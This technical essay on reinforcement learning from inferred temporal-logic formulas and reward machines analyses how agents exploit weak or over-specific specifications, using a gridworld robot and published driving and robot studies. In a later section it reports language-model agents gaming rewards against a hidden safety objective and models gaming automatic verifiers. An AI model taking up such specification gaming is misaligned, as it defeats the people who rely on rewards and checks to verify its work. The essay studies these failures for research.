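A cost per time step works differently. In the gridworld every episode has the same length, so a time cost is one more constant. But suppose the designer ends an episode as soon as the formula becomes false. Under D without its charger, every episode fails, the cheapest failure is the quickest, and the robot should head for the nearest lava. (Discounting, which makes early reward worth more, creates shortcuts of its own under formulas between the two extremes.)

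### Robustness rewards whatever the formula mentions

STL robustness can give different rewards to two runs that both satisfy a formula, because they may satisfy it by different margins. It can't do this for formula A, which mentions no signal and so has no margin. For a formula like C, it gives the agent a reason to keep improving after it has satisfied the formula.

Suppose an STL version of C requires the robot to come within 0.5 metres of a charger within ten seconds and always stay at least 0.2 metres from lava. Its robustness is the smaller of two numbers: 0.5 minus the closest distance to a charger, and the closest distance to lava minus 0.2. The dry route to the charger passes 0.3 metres from lava, while a route through a puddle stays 0.6 metres away. Both routes end on the charger, so their robustness scores are 0.1 and 0.4. They tie under a 0/1 reward, but an agent rewarded for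 robustness should go through the puddle and then charge while wet, because the formula doesn't mention water. The dense reward therefore favours the run the teacher would reject. On another map it might happen to favour the right run, but nothing in the formula makes that likely.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) rewards the agent for being inside a "tube", a moving region chosen so that any path that stays inside it satisfies the formula. The reward is positive throughout the tube and highest at its centre. If the formula allows either of two chargers but the tube leads to only one, the reward favours that charger. This preference comes from how the tube was built, not from the teacher.

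An impossible clause also gives a signal under robustness, and that signal can be dangerous. Suppose an STL version of D requires the robot to come within 0.5 metres of the north-west charger, but a wall cuts the charger off and the closest reachable point is 3 metres away. That clause scores −2.5 at best, while the lava clause scores −0.2 when the robot drives onto lava. Since "and" takes the minimum of the clause scores, the lava clause never affects the total, and the agent has reason to cross lava if that brings it nearer to the wall in time.

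Krsmanović and Finkbeiner describe this masking and a related problem with safety conditions. After one violation, the agent cannot raise the minimum, so its reward may stop changing for the rest of the episode. They add a penalty for every step spent in violation and a separate bonus for progress on each clause. These additions restore some of the lost signal but introduce extra weights to tune.

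Their main reward at each step is the change in the robustness of the run so far. Without discounting, these rewards telescope to the final robustness minus the initial robustness. The agent gets feedback on its progress sooner, but apart from the safety penalty it is still maximizing the final margin. This can favor a policy that succeeds less often. A policy that always succeeds by 0.1 averages 0.1, while one that succeeds by 0.4 half the time and fails by 0.1 otherwise averages 0.15. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* avoids expected robustness as an objective for this reason. It instead builds margins into an automaton's transitions, and this version generally reached wider margins than a yes-or-no version with similar satisfaction rates.

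Earlier evidence was more favourable to robustness. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compared maximizing robustness with maximizing the probability of satisfaction in two simulated navigation tasks. Maximizing robustness did better even on the probability of satisfaction. One plausible explanation is that robustness gives a denser signal, which is easier to learn from, and that this advantage can outweigh a slightly wrong optimum.

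Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's experiments support the part about learning. They trained each method with 20 random seeds and measured how often the policy satisfied the formula:

| Reward | Red, then blue (grid) | Repeated patrol (grid) | Reach goal, avoid hazards (grid) | Reach goal, avoid hazards (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on completion only | 0.02 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| From an automaton | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
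| Robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Robustness with a curriculum | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Dense rewards clearly helped, though in the last task robustness alone did no better than the sparse reward. Every formula was assumed to be correct, and each policy was graded on the formula it had trained on, so the results can't show what happens when the formula is wrong.

LTLf also has a graded version, in which each proposition takes a value between 0 and 1. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, compare graded rewards with yes-or-no rewards in 12 environments. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, the graded reward raised average task completion from 5% to 95%. In small gridworlds the difference was slight, and in Frozen Lake the yes-or-no reward did better, 62% against 59%. They say the size of the gain depends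 on how well a designer can grade the propositions. Straight-line distance to the goal, for instance, ignores obstacles. In at least one environment, a balancing task, their completion measure averages the same two graded quantities that the formula rewards, so it would not reveal a requirement missing from the formula.

### Shaping from the automaton

An automaton offers intermediate rewards without any real-valued signal. *DeepDFA* (2026) uses the distance, within the automaton, to the nearest accepting state. Moving one transition closer earns a reward, and moving away costs one. In the gridworld this gives very different help to different formulas:

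- Under A and B, every state short of a violation is already accepting, so there is no progress to reward.
- Under C, the robot earns a reward for its first charge, wet or dry.
- Under T, stepping in water before charging costs one unit, which the robot recovers on the drying tile.
- Under D, only the north-west charger counts as progress.
- Under E, every step that matches a demonstration earns a reward, which turns a one-in-a-million target into step-by-step copying.

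Shaping thus restores a signal where the automaton still has stages to complete, but the signal only guides the robot toward what the formula specifies. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged when each shaping reward is the change in some potential Φ. If the designer sets Φ to 0 at the end, the shaping rewards of an undiscounted episode add up to −Φ(start), which is the same for every run. A robot under C may therefore learn faster with shaping, but charging wet still earns as much reward as charging dry.

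Shaping also fails for D without its charger. The automaton encodes the formula but not the map, so the goal is still one transition away in it, even though the robot can never make that transition. Adalat and Belardinelli criticise automatic shaping of this kind more generally for considering only paths through the automaton and ignoring the environment's states and actions.

Intermediate rewards that don't follow the potential rule can create new local optima. In a cart-pole task from *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, a cart had to balance a pole while visiting region A and then staying in region B. The reward was 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart reached A and 10 in B. In some of the ten training runs, the cart went no further than A and earned about 800 of the roughly 3,000 available. A second reward machine then ended any episode in which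 the cart stayed on the left for 300 consecutive steps, and all ten runs reached about 3,000. The fix worked because the designers had seen the bad behaviour and could write a formula for it.

Demonstrations can provide a learning signal when the formula rewards every behaviour equally. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, start from STL specifications that may be incomplete, rank the demonstrations by robustness, and reward the states that good demonstrations visited. This reward varies from state to state even when the formula is weak, so the robot can still learn from it. In the gridworld, though, all five demonstrations end at the north-west charger, so the reward would lead the robot there even when the south-east charger is closer.

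## Shortcuts that satisfy a weak formula but not the task

A robot trained under the learned formula C gets a usable signal because some of its episodes succeed and others fail. The training curve rises, and the robot looks competent because every successful episode avoids lava and reaches a charger. But if a puddle lies on the way, the robot may still charge while wet. Such a run is a shortcut because it satisfies C but violates T, and it usually takes fewer steps than doing the task properly.

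### Five routes to a shortcut

The simplest shortcut comes from a dropped clause, such as the drying rule that C lacks. The omission matters more when following the missing rule would take the robot further out of its way. If the only puddle is in a far corner, the shortest route to a charger stays dry, so the robot never needs the rule. But if the puddle lies between the robot and the charger, the shortest route under C goes through it, and the robot earns nothing extra for a detour over the drying tile.

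An "if" rule opens another route when the robot controls the "if" part. Suppose the learner returns

V = G ¬lava ∧ G(water → F(dry ∧ F charge)),

under which a robot that steps in water must later dry off and then charge. All five demonstrations satisfy V, including the dry ones, which never trigger the rule. But V requires charging only after water, so a robot that stays on dry tiles need never charge at all. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a similar loophole in training language models to write formal specifications for programs. A specification with the precondition *false* passes verification because no input ever meets the precondition, and it can score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification. SpecRL therefore gives such specifications a reward of zero. A success rate alone can't expose an avoided trigger. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) shows two equally successful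 paths through FrozenLake, a small grid of ice and holes, that come out opposite on a measure of vacuity.

Sometimes a condition already holds when the episode starts. For example, C ∧ (F water → F dry) requires a robot that gets wet to visit the drying tile at some step, before or after getting wet. The demonstrations satisfy this formula too, since every robot that got wet dried off. But if an episode starts on the drying tile, F dry is true at the first step, and the robot can walk through the puddle and charge while wet. From any other starting tile, it would have to make a detour to the drying tile, so a designer who tests only the usual starting positions may never see the problem.

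The environment can also make a condition true. Suppose an attendant wheels every robot over the drying tile at the end of the day, before the episode closes. F dry then becomes true whatever the robot does, and the robot can again charge while wet. A trace records which propositions were true, but not who made them true. This affects T as well, because F charge is satisfied even if someone carries the robot to a charger. A teacher who would reject that run needs another proposition, such as "the robot is moving under its own power", before any formula can express the task.

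The last shortcut comes from time windows. If no demonstration lasts longer than 12 steps, the clauses G ¬lava and "no lava during the first 12 steps" fit the data equally well. But in a 40-step episode, the windowed clause lets the robot cross lava from step 13 onwards. If the safe route is long, the robot can wait on a blank tile until the window ends and then take the direct route across the lava.

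### Discounting breaks the tie

In the gridworld as described so far, charging wet under C merely ties with doing the task properly. The reward arrives at the end of an episode of fixed length, so discounting would multiply the reward of every accepted run by the same factor. Suppose instead that the reward arrives at the first charge and the episode ends there. With a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 after n steps is worth γⁿ at the start. The robot can wade through the puddle and charge after 5 steps, or visit the drying tile on the way and charge after 9. C accepts both runs:

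| Discount factor | Charge wet, 5 steps | Dry first, 9 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.035 | 4.4 |

Any discount factor below 1 turns the tie into a strict preference for charging wet. Under T with a factor of 0.9, charging wet earns 0 and drying first earns 0.39, so drying first remains the better choice despite the discounting.

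An agent may still be pushed to finish quickly without a discount. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that if a racer risks entering a losing state at every step, an agent will run as fast as possible even when its only task is to win. Likewise, a gridworld robot that breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step completes the 5-step route with probability 0.59 and the 9-step route with probability 0.39. Maximizing the probability of satisfying C then favours charging wet, by the same margin as a discount factor of 0.9.

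Exploration also favors the shortcut. A robot that picks among four moves at random follows a particular 5-step route with probability 1/4⁵, about 1 in 1,000, and a particular 9-step route with probability 1/4⁹, about 1 in 260,000. The shortcut is therefore far more likely to earn the first reward, and the learner then repeats whatever earned it. I think this biases the learner toward the shortcut even when both routes would earn the same total reward.

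Discounting can also favour the wrong behaviour when the formula is correct. Suppose that under T a 5-step route succeeds only 70% of the time, because it runs beside lava on slippery tiles, while a 9-step route always succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.7 × 0.59 = 0.41 and the safe one 0.39. A designer who sees the robot slide into lava might blame the formula instead of the discount. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) similarly argues that the finite-horizon, discounted view of the environment in reward machines can miss intuitive specifications and lead to undesirable behaviour. The paper proposes automata over infinite runs instead, and uses Q-learning to train an agent that keeps patrolling while avoiding a hazard.

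### A car that stopped too far ahead

The clearest published case of a shortcut under an inferred formula comes from a simulated car. *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains two neural networks in alternation. The inference network represents an STL formula and estimates its robustness on any run. Its training favours simple formulas that the demonstrations satisfy and the negative examples violate, with a wide margin between the two groups. The policy network then learns to maximize the formula's average robustness. Its runs are added to the data as negative examples, including ones that a designer would not think to record, and the inference network trains again. The cycle repeats until no formula fully separates the policy's runs from the demonstrations.

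Liu and colleagues train the policy by following the gradient of the robustness rather than by trial and error. They assume that the agent's dynamics are a known, differentiable function, so they can calculate how a small change in the policy's parameters would change the robustness. The motion of other vehicles comes from recordings. Like reinforcement learning, this method optimizes the policy to score highly on the formula, but it searches differently, so the study can't show how often reinforcement learning would find the same shortcuts.

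In the driving study, a car approaches an unmarked crosswalk in fog. Another car ahead in the next lane blocks its view, so the first car has to judge from the other car's braking whether a pedestrian is crossing. The data were 800 simulated runs of 57 steps each, half good and half bad, with and without pedestrians. In the good runs, the car stopped when the other car stopped and otherwise kept going. In the bad runs, it stopped when there was no pedestrian or failed to slow down when there was one.

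After the first round, the trained car did stop for pedestrians, but it drove so fast that it came to rest far ahead of the other car, which Liu and colleagues note can be dangerous. No run in the original data showed this fault. A formula could therefore separate the good runs from the bad ones without limiting the speed enough to prevent it. The fast runs then became negative examples, and after three rounds the learned formula was:

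(G[45,47] (v_other > 2.35) ∧ G[20,57] (v_car > 1.31) ∧ G[24,46] (v_car < 5.55))
∨ (F[42,55] (v_other < 2.94) ∧ F[20,57] (v_car < 0.01) ∧ G[24,46] (v_car < 5.55))

The brackets give time windows in steps. If the other car keeps moving, the car must keep moving, and if the other car slows, the car must eventually stop. Both halves of the formula now contain a speed bound of 5.55 between steps 24 and 46. In the driving simulator, the final policy stopped in front of the pedestrian.

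The final formula still accepts several kinds of bad driving. It includes speeds but not positions, so it does not require the car to stop near the crosswalk. Because both cars start at rest, a car that stays put until step 20 has met the stopping condition, and it may then drive over the crosswalk if it can get that far in the remaining 37 steps. The condition on the other car also has a gap. If the other car keeps its speed through step 47 and brakes for a late pedestrian at step 50, both halves of the formula apply, and the car can satisfy the half that requires it to keep going. Liu and colleagues note that exactly one half applied in every recorded run, so their data could not reveal this gap.

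If the car can reverse, maximizing robustness, the margin by which it satisfies the formula, would reward backing up more than stopping. A stationary car satisfies "speed below 0.01" by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues also added a rule by hand that keeps the speed above −1 and at most 10. Reversing at 0.495 would satisfy both the stopping condition and the lower limit by 0.505. Liu and colleagues assume that the car only moves forward, and in their simulation it stood still at the last step. This loophole follows from the printed formula, and nobody has reported a policy using it.

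Liu and colleagues also used the hand-written rule to test adaptation. They lowered its upper speed limit from 10 to 4, as if for road works, and retrained the policy without new demonstrations. The new policy obeyed the lower limit and the learned rules, although both cars in the recordings had exceeded that limit. A limit of 1 would not have worked, because the formula requires a speed above 1.31 whenever the other car keeps moving. *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the work, describes fine-tuning the policy after such edits.

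### A formula without the obstacle

The other study used a simulated wheeled robot and 300 demonstrations of 20 steps, with no negative examples at the start. A policy with random parameters supplied the first ones. In every demonstration, the robot went to region A or region B, then to region C, and avoided an obstacle throughout. The inference network received the robot's distances to the centres of all three regions and of the obstacle. After four rounds, it produced:

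(F[2,14] (d_A < 1.5) ∨ F[4,12] (d_B < 0.86)) ∧ F[12,20] (d_C < 0.69)

The learned formula leaves out the obstacle. Liu and colleagues explain that the formula could classify the data without it and that their training encourages simple formulas. The formula is therefore too weak, because a robot can run straight through the obstacle and still satisfy the formula by reaching the regions on time. The formula is also too specific. A robot that avoids the obstacle and reaches A at step 15 and C at step 20 does the task in the right order, but it violates the formula because it misses the time window for A.

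The formula doesn't explicitly require the robot to visit A or B before C, so the order depends on these windows. The robot usually has to visit A or B first because their windows open earlier, but the windows for A and C overlap from step 12 to step 14. If A and C are close enough together, a robot can visit C at step 12 and A at step 14, in the wrong order, and still satisfy the formula.

The trained robot went to B from every starting position, though the formula also allows A. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the robustness score, which is no higher when the robot chooses different regions from different starts. The clause for C caps the total score at 0.69, so once the robot passes close enough to the centre of A or B, it gains nothing by getting closer or switching to the other region.

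### If the robot obeys the missing rule anyway

According to Liu and colleagues, the final robot policy did the task even though its formula omitted the obstacle. The missing clause did no harm for that policy on that map, because a policy succeeds if its runs satisfy the target formula, however the reward was worded.

The conclusion doesn't hold on a different map. If someone moves the obstacle onto the robot's path from B to C, running through it leaves the robustness unchanged, so retraining gives the robot no reason to go around. The numerical reward in Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' experiment failed in the same way, leading an agent into lava after they removed a charger. They note that a discount factor other than their 0.69 might have prevented this, but that someone would have to supervise the search for it. Their reward was a sum over individual states, not a formula, so the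 experiment supports the general point that an agent can obey a rule by accident, but doesn't test it for temporal logic.

Retraining is also one of the main reasons to infer a formula, since a designer who only wanted to repeat the demonstrations could train the robot to copy them. The speed-limit test shows what a formula adds, but a missing clause becomes dangerous in the same situation, because the optimizer starts again with only the written conditions to constrain it.

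However, a person who knows the task can read the formula, see that it doesn't mention d_O, the distance to the obstacle, and add a clause such as G(d_O > 1) by hand, as Liu and colleagues did with their speed rule. This works for a requirement that the reader remembers, but it would have been harder to notice in advance that the first driving formula allowed the car to stop too far ahead.

### What the adversarial rounds correct

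Another objection is that the method treats every run of the policy as a negative example, even if the teacher would have accepted it, so each round should push the formula towards the demonstrations and away from the task. Liu and colleagues partly intend this, because they want the boundary of the formula to lie close to the demonstrations so that the policy resembles the expert's. One would expect this to produce narrow windows like those in the robot's formula.

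Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecompGAIL*, found a related problem in traffic simulation, where a neural network learns to tell simulated driving from real driving and the simulated drivers learn to fool it. The network penalized a car that was driving realistically when the cars around it interacted unrealistically. It did not produce a formula, but the result shows that a model trained to separate two sets of runs can use any difference between them, including differences unrelated to the car's own behaviour.

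Still, the rounds stop short of full imitation. The driving formula allowed a policy that no demonstration showed. A formula that only listed the recorded runs, like E in the gridworld, would have become impossible to satisfy under the new speed limit, because the recorded cars exceeded it. The robot's formula also left out the obstacle, even though every demonstrator avoided it.

The difference between the two studies comes from which errors produced negative examples. In the driving study, the first formula allowed speeding, the policy sped, and the resulting runs made a speed bound useful. In the robot study, the final formula could separate the data without an obstacle clause, so any earlier run through the obstacle must also have broken some other condition. The rounds can add a clause only when it is needed to classify a run in the data, so they are good at closing shortcuts that the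 policy takes during training but leave open those that would work only on another map or from another starting position.

### Other cases, and why there are few

Few known published cases show an agent exploiting an inferred formula or reward machine, partly because many studies of inference stop once they have a formula, and many studies of training assume that the formula is correct. Studies of hand-written rewards provide some related evidence. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small gridworlds for language models, with an observed reward that leaves out a hidden safety objective, much as C leaves out the drying rule. Without any training on the task, leading models earned high observed reward while doing worse on the hidden objective. The paper attributes this to poor exploration, since the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once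 and settled on it before discovering the safe one. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained on reasoning tasks produced answers that met an automatic checker's criteria while avoiding the intended reasoning.

Wrong labels can make a correct reward machine behave like a weak one. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, used a model that interprets images to decide which propositions hold. One task was to open both a drawer and a window. When the reward machine treated every label as correct, the robot succeeded in 59% of episodes. Success rose to 98%, the same as with perfect labels, when the machine kept a probability for each of its states and used known constraints, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. Keeping probabilities without these constraints gave only 49%. The policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, so the agent could not seek out labelling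 errors, and the low scores show the effect of misplaced rewards. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) also finds pitfalls in naive ways of handling uncertain labels.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) compared the two kinds of error more directly by randomly turning some negative rewards positive or some positive rewards negative. False positives damaged learning much more. With false negatives, an agent can still learn as long as some ways of reaching the goal earn reward, though it may learn more slowly or end up with a worse policy. A formula that is too weak produces false positives, and one that is too specific produces false negatives. But a weak formula's errors are in one way worse than random ones, because C rewards the same wet charge every time and the agent can rely on that reward.

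Research on learning reward machines during training offers few examples of lasting exploitation because the environment supplies the true reward. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) alternates between inferring an automaton and training an agent on it, and the agent can recover from an automaton that is wrong in the first training loop. In the gridworld, an automaton for C would predict a reward of 1 for charging while wet. The agent would try it and receive 0, and the mismatch would force the learner to add a state that tracks whether the agent is wet. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that noisy labels weaken this check, because a mismatch may come from a sensor error and a learner that tries to explain every mismatch will overfit to those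 errors. A learner that has only demonstrations gets no such mismatch, because the environment gives no reward of its own and the formula for C counts charging while wet as a success.

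## Formulas that memorize the demonstrations

A learner that has only demonstrations also can't tell which of their shared features the teacher cares about. All five gridworld demonstrations end at the north-west charger, perhaps because it was closer or out of habit. If the learner treats this as a requirement, it returns D, the target formula T with the clause F nw added. If it treats every recorded detail as a requirement, it returns E, which accepts only the five demonstrated traces.

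### Order, place, timing and numeric bounds

A learner can easily mistake an accidental order for a required one. Suppose a teacher puts five objects on a table in a random order each time, and the task allows any order. The probability that a given pair appears in the same order in all n demonstrations is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Five objects form ten pairs, so on average five pairs keep the same order across two demonstrations, and about 0.6 do across five. Each such pair supports an ordering clause that the teacher never intended. A teacher's habits can make such pairs more common, which may be why the dinner-table formula requires the fork before the spoon.

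In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) infer an automaton instead of a formula. Each state records which sub-goals the robot has completed, and a transition exists only if some demonstration made it. Four blocks can be put in their places in 24 orders, but if every demonstration uses the same order, the automaton accepts only that one. Demonstrations that have completed the same sub-goals share a state, so varied demonstrations can lead the automaton to accept orders that none of them used. For example, runs in the orders 1-2-3-4 and 2-1-4-3 reach the same state after the second block, so the automaton also accepts 1-2-4-3 and 2-1-3-4. Even so, allowing all 24 orders takes at least 12 demonstrations, because there are 12 ways to choose the first and second block and each demonstration shows only one.

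The formula F nw memorizes a place, and the sub-goals in Baert and colleagues' method memorize coordinates. The method finds positions that recur across the demonstrations and turns each cluster into a sub-goal with a centre and a radius. If the teacher meant to put a block next to a tray and someone later moves the tray, the sub-goal stays at the old position. A learner can also memorize an object, for example by requiring the red cup when any cup would do.

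E memorizes timing, because it fixes the step at which each proposition holds. Suppose the north-west charger is six tiles north and six tiles west of the start, across open blank ground. All 924 twelve-step routes to it produce the same trace up to charging, so E does not distinguish between them. But it rejects a slower route over the same ground. If the vocabulary had a separate proposition for every tile, E would accept only the exact routes that the teacher took.

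Numeric bounds in STL formulas can fit the data too tightly. Suppose a learner sets the limits on a quantity such as arrival time to the smallest and largest values in n demonstrations. A new run by the same teacher, drawn from the same continuous distribution, falls within those limits with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With five demonstrations that is 2/3. A formula with three such limits on independent quantities then accepts only (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the teacher's new runs. With 100 demonstrations, such a formula accepts 94%.

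One way to tell a requirement from an accident is to consider how much extra effort the demonstrator spent on it. *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) assumes that the demonstrator tries to minimize some quantity, such as path length, while doing the task. In a toy problem, the demonstrator had to enter a box on the way to a goal. A competing method that fits bounds tightly around the demonstrated path returned different boxes from different runs, since many boxes fit equally tightly. The paper's method recovered the box exactly by using the fact that a shortest path bends only where it has to, so the bend marks an edge of the box.

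The same assumption helps with places and orders. Their learner tries short formulas before long ones. For each formula, it searches for a run that satisfies the formula at a lower cost than the demonstration. If it finds one, it rejects the formula as too weak to explain the demonstration's higher cost. In a simulated drink-serving task, both demonstrations passed through a region where the robot could have handed over the cup. The learned formula leaves this region out because passing through it did not add to the cost. In the gridworld, if the north-west charger was always the nearest, T already explains the demonstrations and F nw is unnecessary. If the teacher walked past the south-east charger to get there, the longer walk is evidence for F nw. This all depends on the teacher being close to optimal and on the learner knowing, or correctly inferring, the cost.

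### What the extra requirements cost

Under D, a robot that crosses water, dries off and charges in the south-east has solved the task but earns 0, the same as a robot that drives into lava. Training can then teach the robot to avoid the south-east charger, because a policy-gradient method lowers the probability of every episode that earned 0 when the batch also contains some successes. E also penalizes improvements, because an agent that finds a shorter route than the teacher's earns nothing for it.

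E also gives the robot no reason to recover from a disturbance. If someone bumps the robot one tile off course, it can still satisfy T by continuing to a charger. But it will probably arrive a step or two late, and once its trace differs from all five demonstrations, nothing it does later can earn reward under E.

Each extra requirement also makes the first reward harder to find. A robot that has to place five objects, three of them in a fixed order, satisfies the true task with probability 1/6 if it picks the order at random. If the formula has memorized the order of all five objects, the probability falls to 1/120, and the average wait for a first reward rises from 6 episodes to 120. With eight objects, the probability is still 1/6 for the true task but falls to 1/40,320 for a formula that has memorized the full order.

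A formula that is too specific can also make the robot less safe, as D did on the map with the slippery tile. Suppose all the demonstrations used the slippery route, which succeeds with probability 0.6, and none used the safe route to the south-east charger. Let q be the probability that the robot takes the demonstrated route:

| Policy | Expected reward under E | Probability of satisfying T |
|---|---|---|
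| Always the safe route (q = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| A mixture | 0.6q | 1 − 0.4q |
| Always the demonstrated route (q = 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent rewarded by E raises q to 1. As its reward rises, it becomes less likely to satisfy T, and the fully trained robot ends up in lava in 40% of its runs. A designer who sees a 60% success rate may conclude that the robot needs more training, but its behavior is already optimal under E. The agent would make the same choice if the demonstrated route succeeded only 1% of the time, because the safe route earns no reward. If the five demonstrations carry different risks, the agent picks the one it can reproduce most reliably, but it still ignores routes that were not demonstrated.

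The demonstrations don't show this risk. A teacher who records only acceptable runs can collect five successes on the slippery route in about eight attempts, and the learner receives no data from the failures. If the teacher recorded every run, the probability of five successes in a row would be only 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

### Asking the teacher about uncertain runs

More demonstrations of the same kind can make memorization worse. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) compared adding demonstrations with having the robot perform a run itself and ask the teacher whether it was acceptable. The robot keeps a probability for every candidate formula and updates it with the clause-counting likelihood described earlier. It estimates the chance that the teacher would accept a run by adding up the probabilities of the formulas that accept it. The robot then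 trains a policy to produce a run for which this estimate is as close as possible to 0.5.

The paper's example has two formulas. The first, with probability 0.7, forbids placing the fork and requires placing the bowl. The second, with probability 0.3, also requires placing the plate before the bowl. (The paper at one point states the implication backwards. Every run that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the looser one.) Placing the plate and then the bowl would teach the robot nothing about which formula is correct, since both accept it. Placing only the bowl would distinguish them, since only the looser formula accepts it.

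In the gridworld, suppose T and D are the only candidates and start out equally probable. After two demonstrations that end in the north-west, D's extra clause makes it 2² = 4 times as probable as T, so D has a probability of 0.8. The best run for the robot to ask about is a proper run to the south-east charger, which T accepts and D rejects. If the teacher accepts this run, D is practically eliminated. If the teacher instead gives three more demonstrations that end in the north-west, D becomes 2⁵ = 32 times as probable as T and its probability rises to 0.97, so the robot becomes more confident in the wrong formula.

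Shah and colleagues tested this in simulated tasks with up to five waypoints to visit and up to five threats to avoid. The learner began with two demonstrations and then received one to six further runs, which were either questions chosen as above, runs of random actions labelled by the teacher, or more demonstrations. For each number of further runs, they drew 200 target formulas. They measured the learner's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities. They measured its accuracy by the number of clauses a formula shares with the target, divided by the number of clauses that appear in either. By this measure, D scores 3/4 against T, and C scores 2/3.

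A learner given only demonstrations became about as confident as one that asked chosen questions, but its beliefs were less similar to the target, and the gap in median similarity grew with the number of runs. Random runs reduced the uncertainty more slowly. Under the likelihood, when the teacher rejects a run that both T and D also reject, the odds between them change by only 7%, which may explain the slower reduction.

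Shah and colleagues suggest that the confident errors may come from "confirmation bias", in which repeated demonstrations favour an over-constrained formula that fits them all. The gridworld calculation shows that their likelihood can produce this effect. But both missing and superfluous clauses lower the similarity score, so the averages do not show how much of the gap came from overly strict formulas.

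*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) gives further evidence that the choice of question matters. Its method infers a reward machine from the actions an expert prefers after different histories. In a small warehouse gridworld, the method used questions about pairs of histories that split 100 sampled candidate machines as evenly as possible. It found the right machine, apart from the names of its parts, in all 15 trials by the time the histories were 12 steps long. With random pairs, it had found no useful constraint even at 20 steps. These questions concern the expert's behaviour, not whether a run is acceptable, so the numbers do not apply directly to formulas.

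Shah and colleagues also had 27 people teach a robot arm to set a table, with two demonstrations and three questions each. Twenty-one of them taught it to place all five objects, with the dinner plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. The true formula was the most probable for 14 of these 21, and for four others the most probable formula differed from it by one clause. The other six taught a task in which the dinner plate and bowl were required, the fork and knife were optional, and the small plate was forbidden. The true formula was the most probable for only two of them, and for two others the most probable formula differed from it by one clause.

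Optional objects make memorization more likely. If a person happens to place an optional fork in both demonstrations, those demonstrations support a clause that requires it. However, only six people taught the second task, too few to establish that it was harder to learn. All six also taught the robot remotely, while 15 of the 21 people on the fixed task were in the room with it.

After training, the robot performed three test runs for each participant and never set the table incorrectly. This can happen even with an imperfect formula because, by the earlier inclusion result, an extra clause does no harm beyond a possible loss of variety as long as the robot can still satisfy it. The test runs started with all five objects available, so a robot whose formula wrongly required the fork could still place it. A test with the fork missing would have been more informative.

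### New starting states

A start that no demonstration covered can make a harmless extra clause impossible to satisfy, as with the half-set table. In the gridworld, suppose the robot begins farther from the north-west charger than it did in any demonstration. It can't reach the charger by any of the recorded times, so no run satisfies E. If it begins closer, it has to waste steps to arrive at a recorded time. D is easier to satisfy, but a robot that starts next to the south-east charger still has to cross the whole map. If the episode ends before it gets across, D is impossible too, even though the robot could have satisfied T in one move.

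A missing part can also stop a robot that has memorized one order. Baert and colleagues describe factory robots that stand idle when the part for the next step is missing, even though they could work on another sub-assembly. Their robot learned from nine demonstrations to build two stacks of two blocks each. The demonstrations varied enough for the learned automaton to accept all six orders in which each bottom block comes before the block on top of it. When the camera couldn't find the yellow block during a run, the robot switched to another sub-goal and revised its plan twice. A robot that had seen only one order would have had no permitted next step.

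Chou and colleagues also used learned formulas to plan runs from new starting positions for a simulated robot arm and a quadrotor. Their formulas specify the regions to visit and the ordering constraints, but not the path between regions, so a planner can find a new path from each start.

### Changed environments and the transfer claim

Once someone removes the north-west charger, every policy scores zero under D, although T is still easy to satisfy in the south-east. A single unnecessary clause therefore makes the rest of the formula useless as a reward, including the clause that forbids lava.

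Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues claim that formulas are more robust to such changes than Markovian rewards. Their evidence is the charger-removal experiment described earlier, in which a learned numerical reward failed. They argue that the complete formula can still be satisfied after such a change, so an agent that maximizes satisfaction has to recharge and avoid the lava.

The logic is sound, but the comparison is uneven. The numerical reward had to capture lava avoidance from demonstrations, whereas the formula's lava clause was built in. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an inferred lava clause would have survived. Also, no agent was trained on the formula in the changed map, since the case for the formula rests on the existence of a satisfying run.

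The experiment also provides little evidence about memorized locations. The numerical reward used the features "lava tile", "recharge tile" and "is wet", none of which refers to a location, so memorizing one did not cause its failure.

Whether a formula transfers also depends on its propositions. The formula of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues refers to tile colours, and every yellow tile is a charger, so the robot can still satisfy the formula after losing one charger if it can reach another. If *nw* had been in their vocabulary and D among the candidates, their scoring rule would have ranked D above T, for the reason given earlier. The transfer claim therefore holds only if the propositions describe the task rather than the demonstration. For example, "on the tile in row 2, column 3" stops meaning "on a charger" once someone moves the charger.

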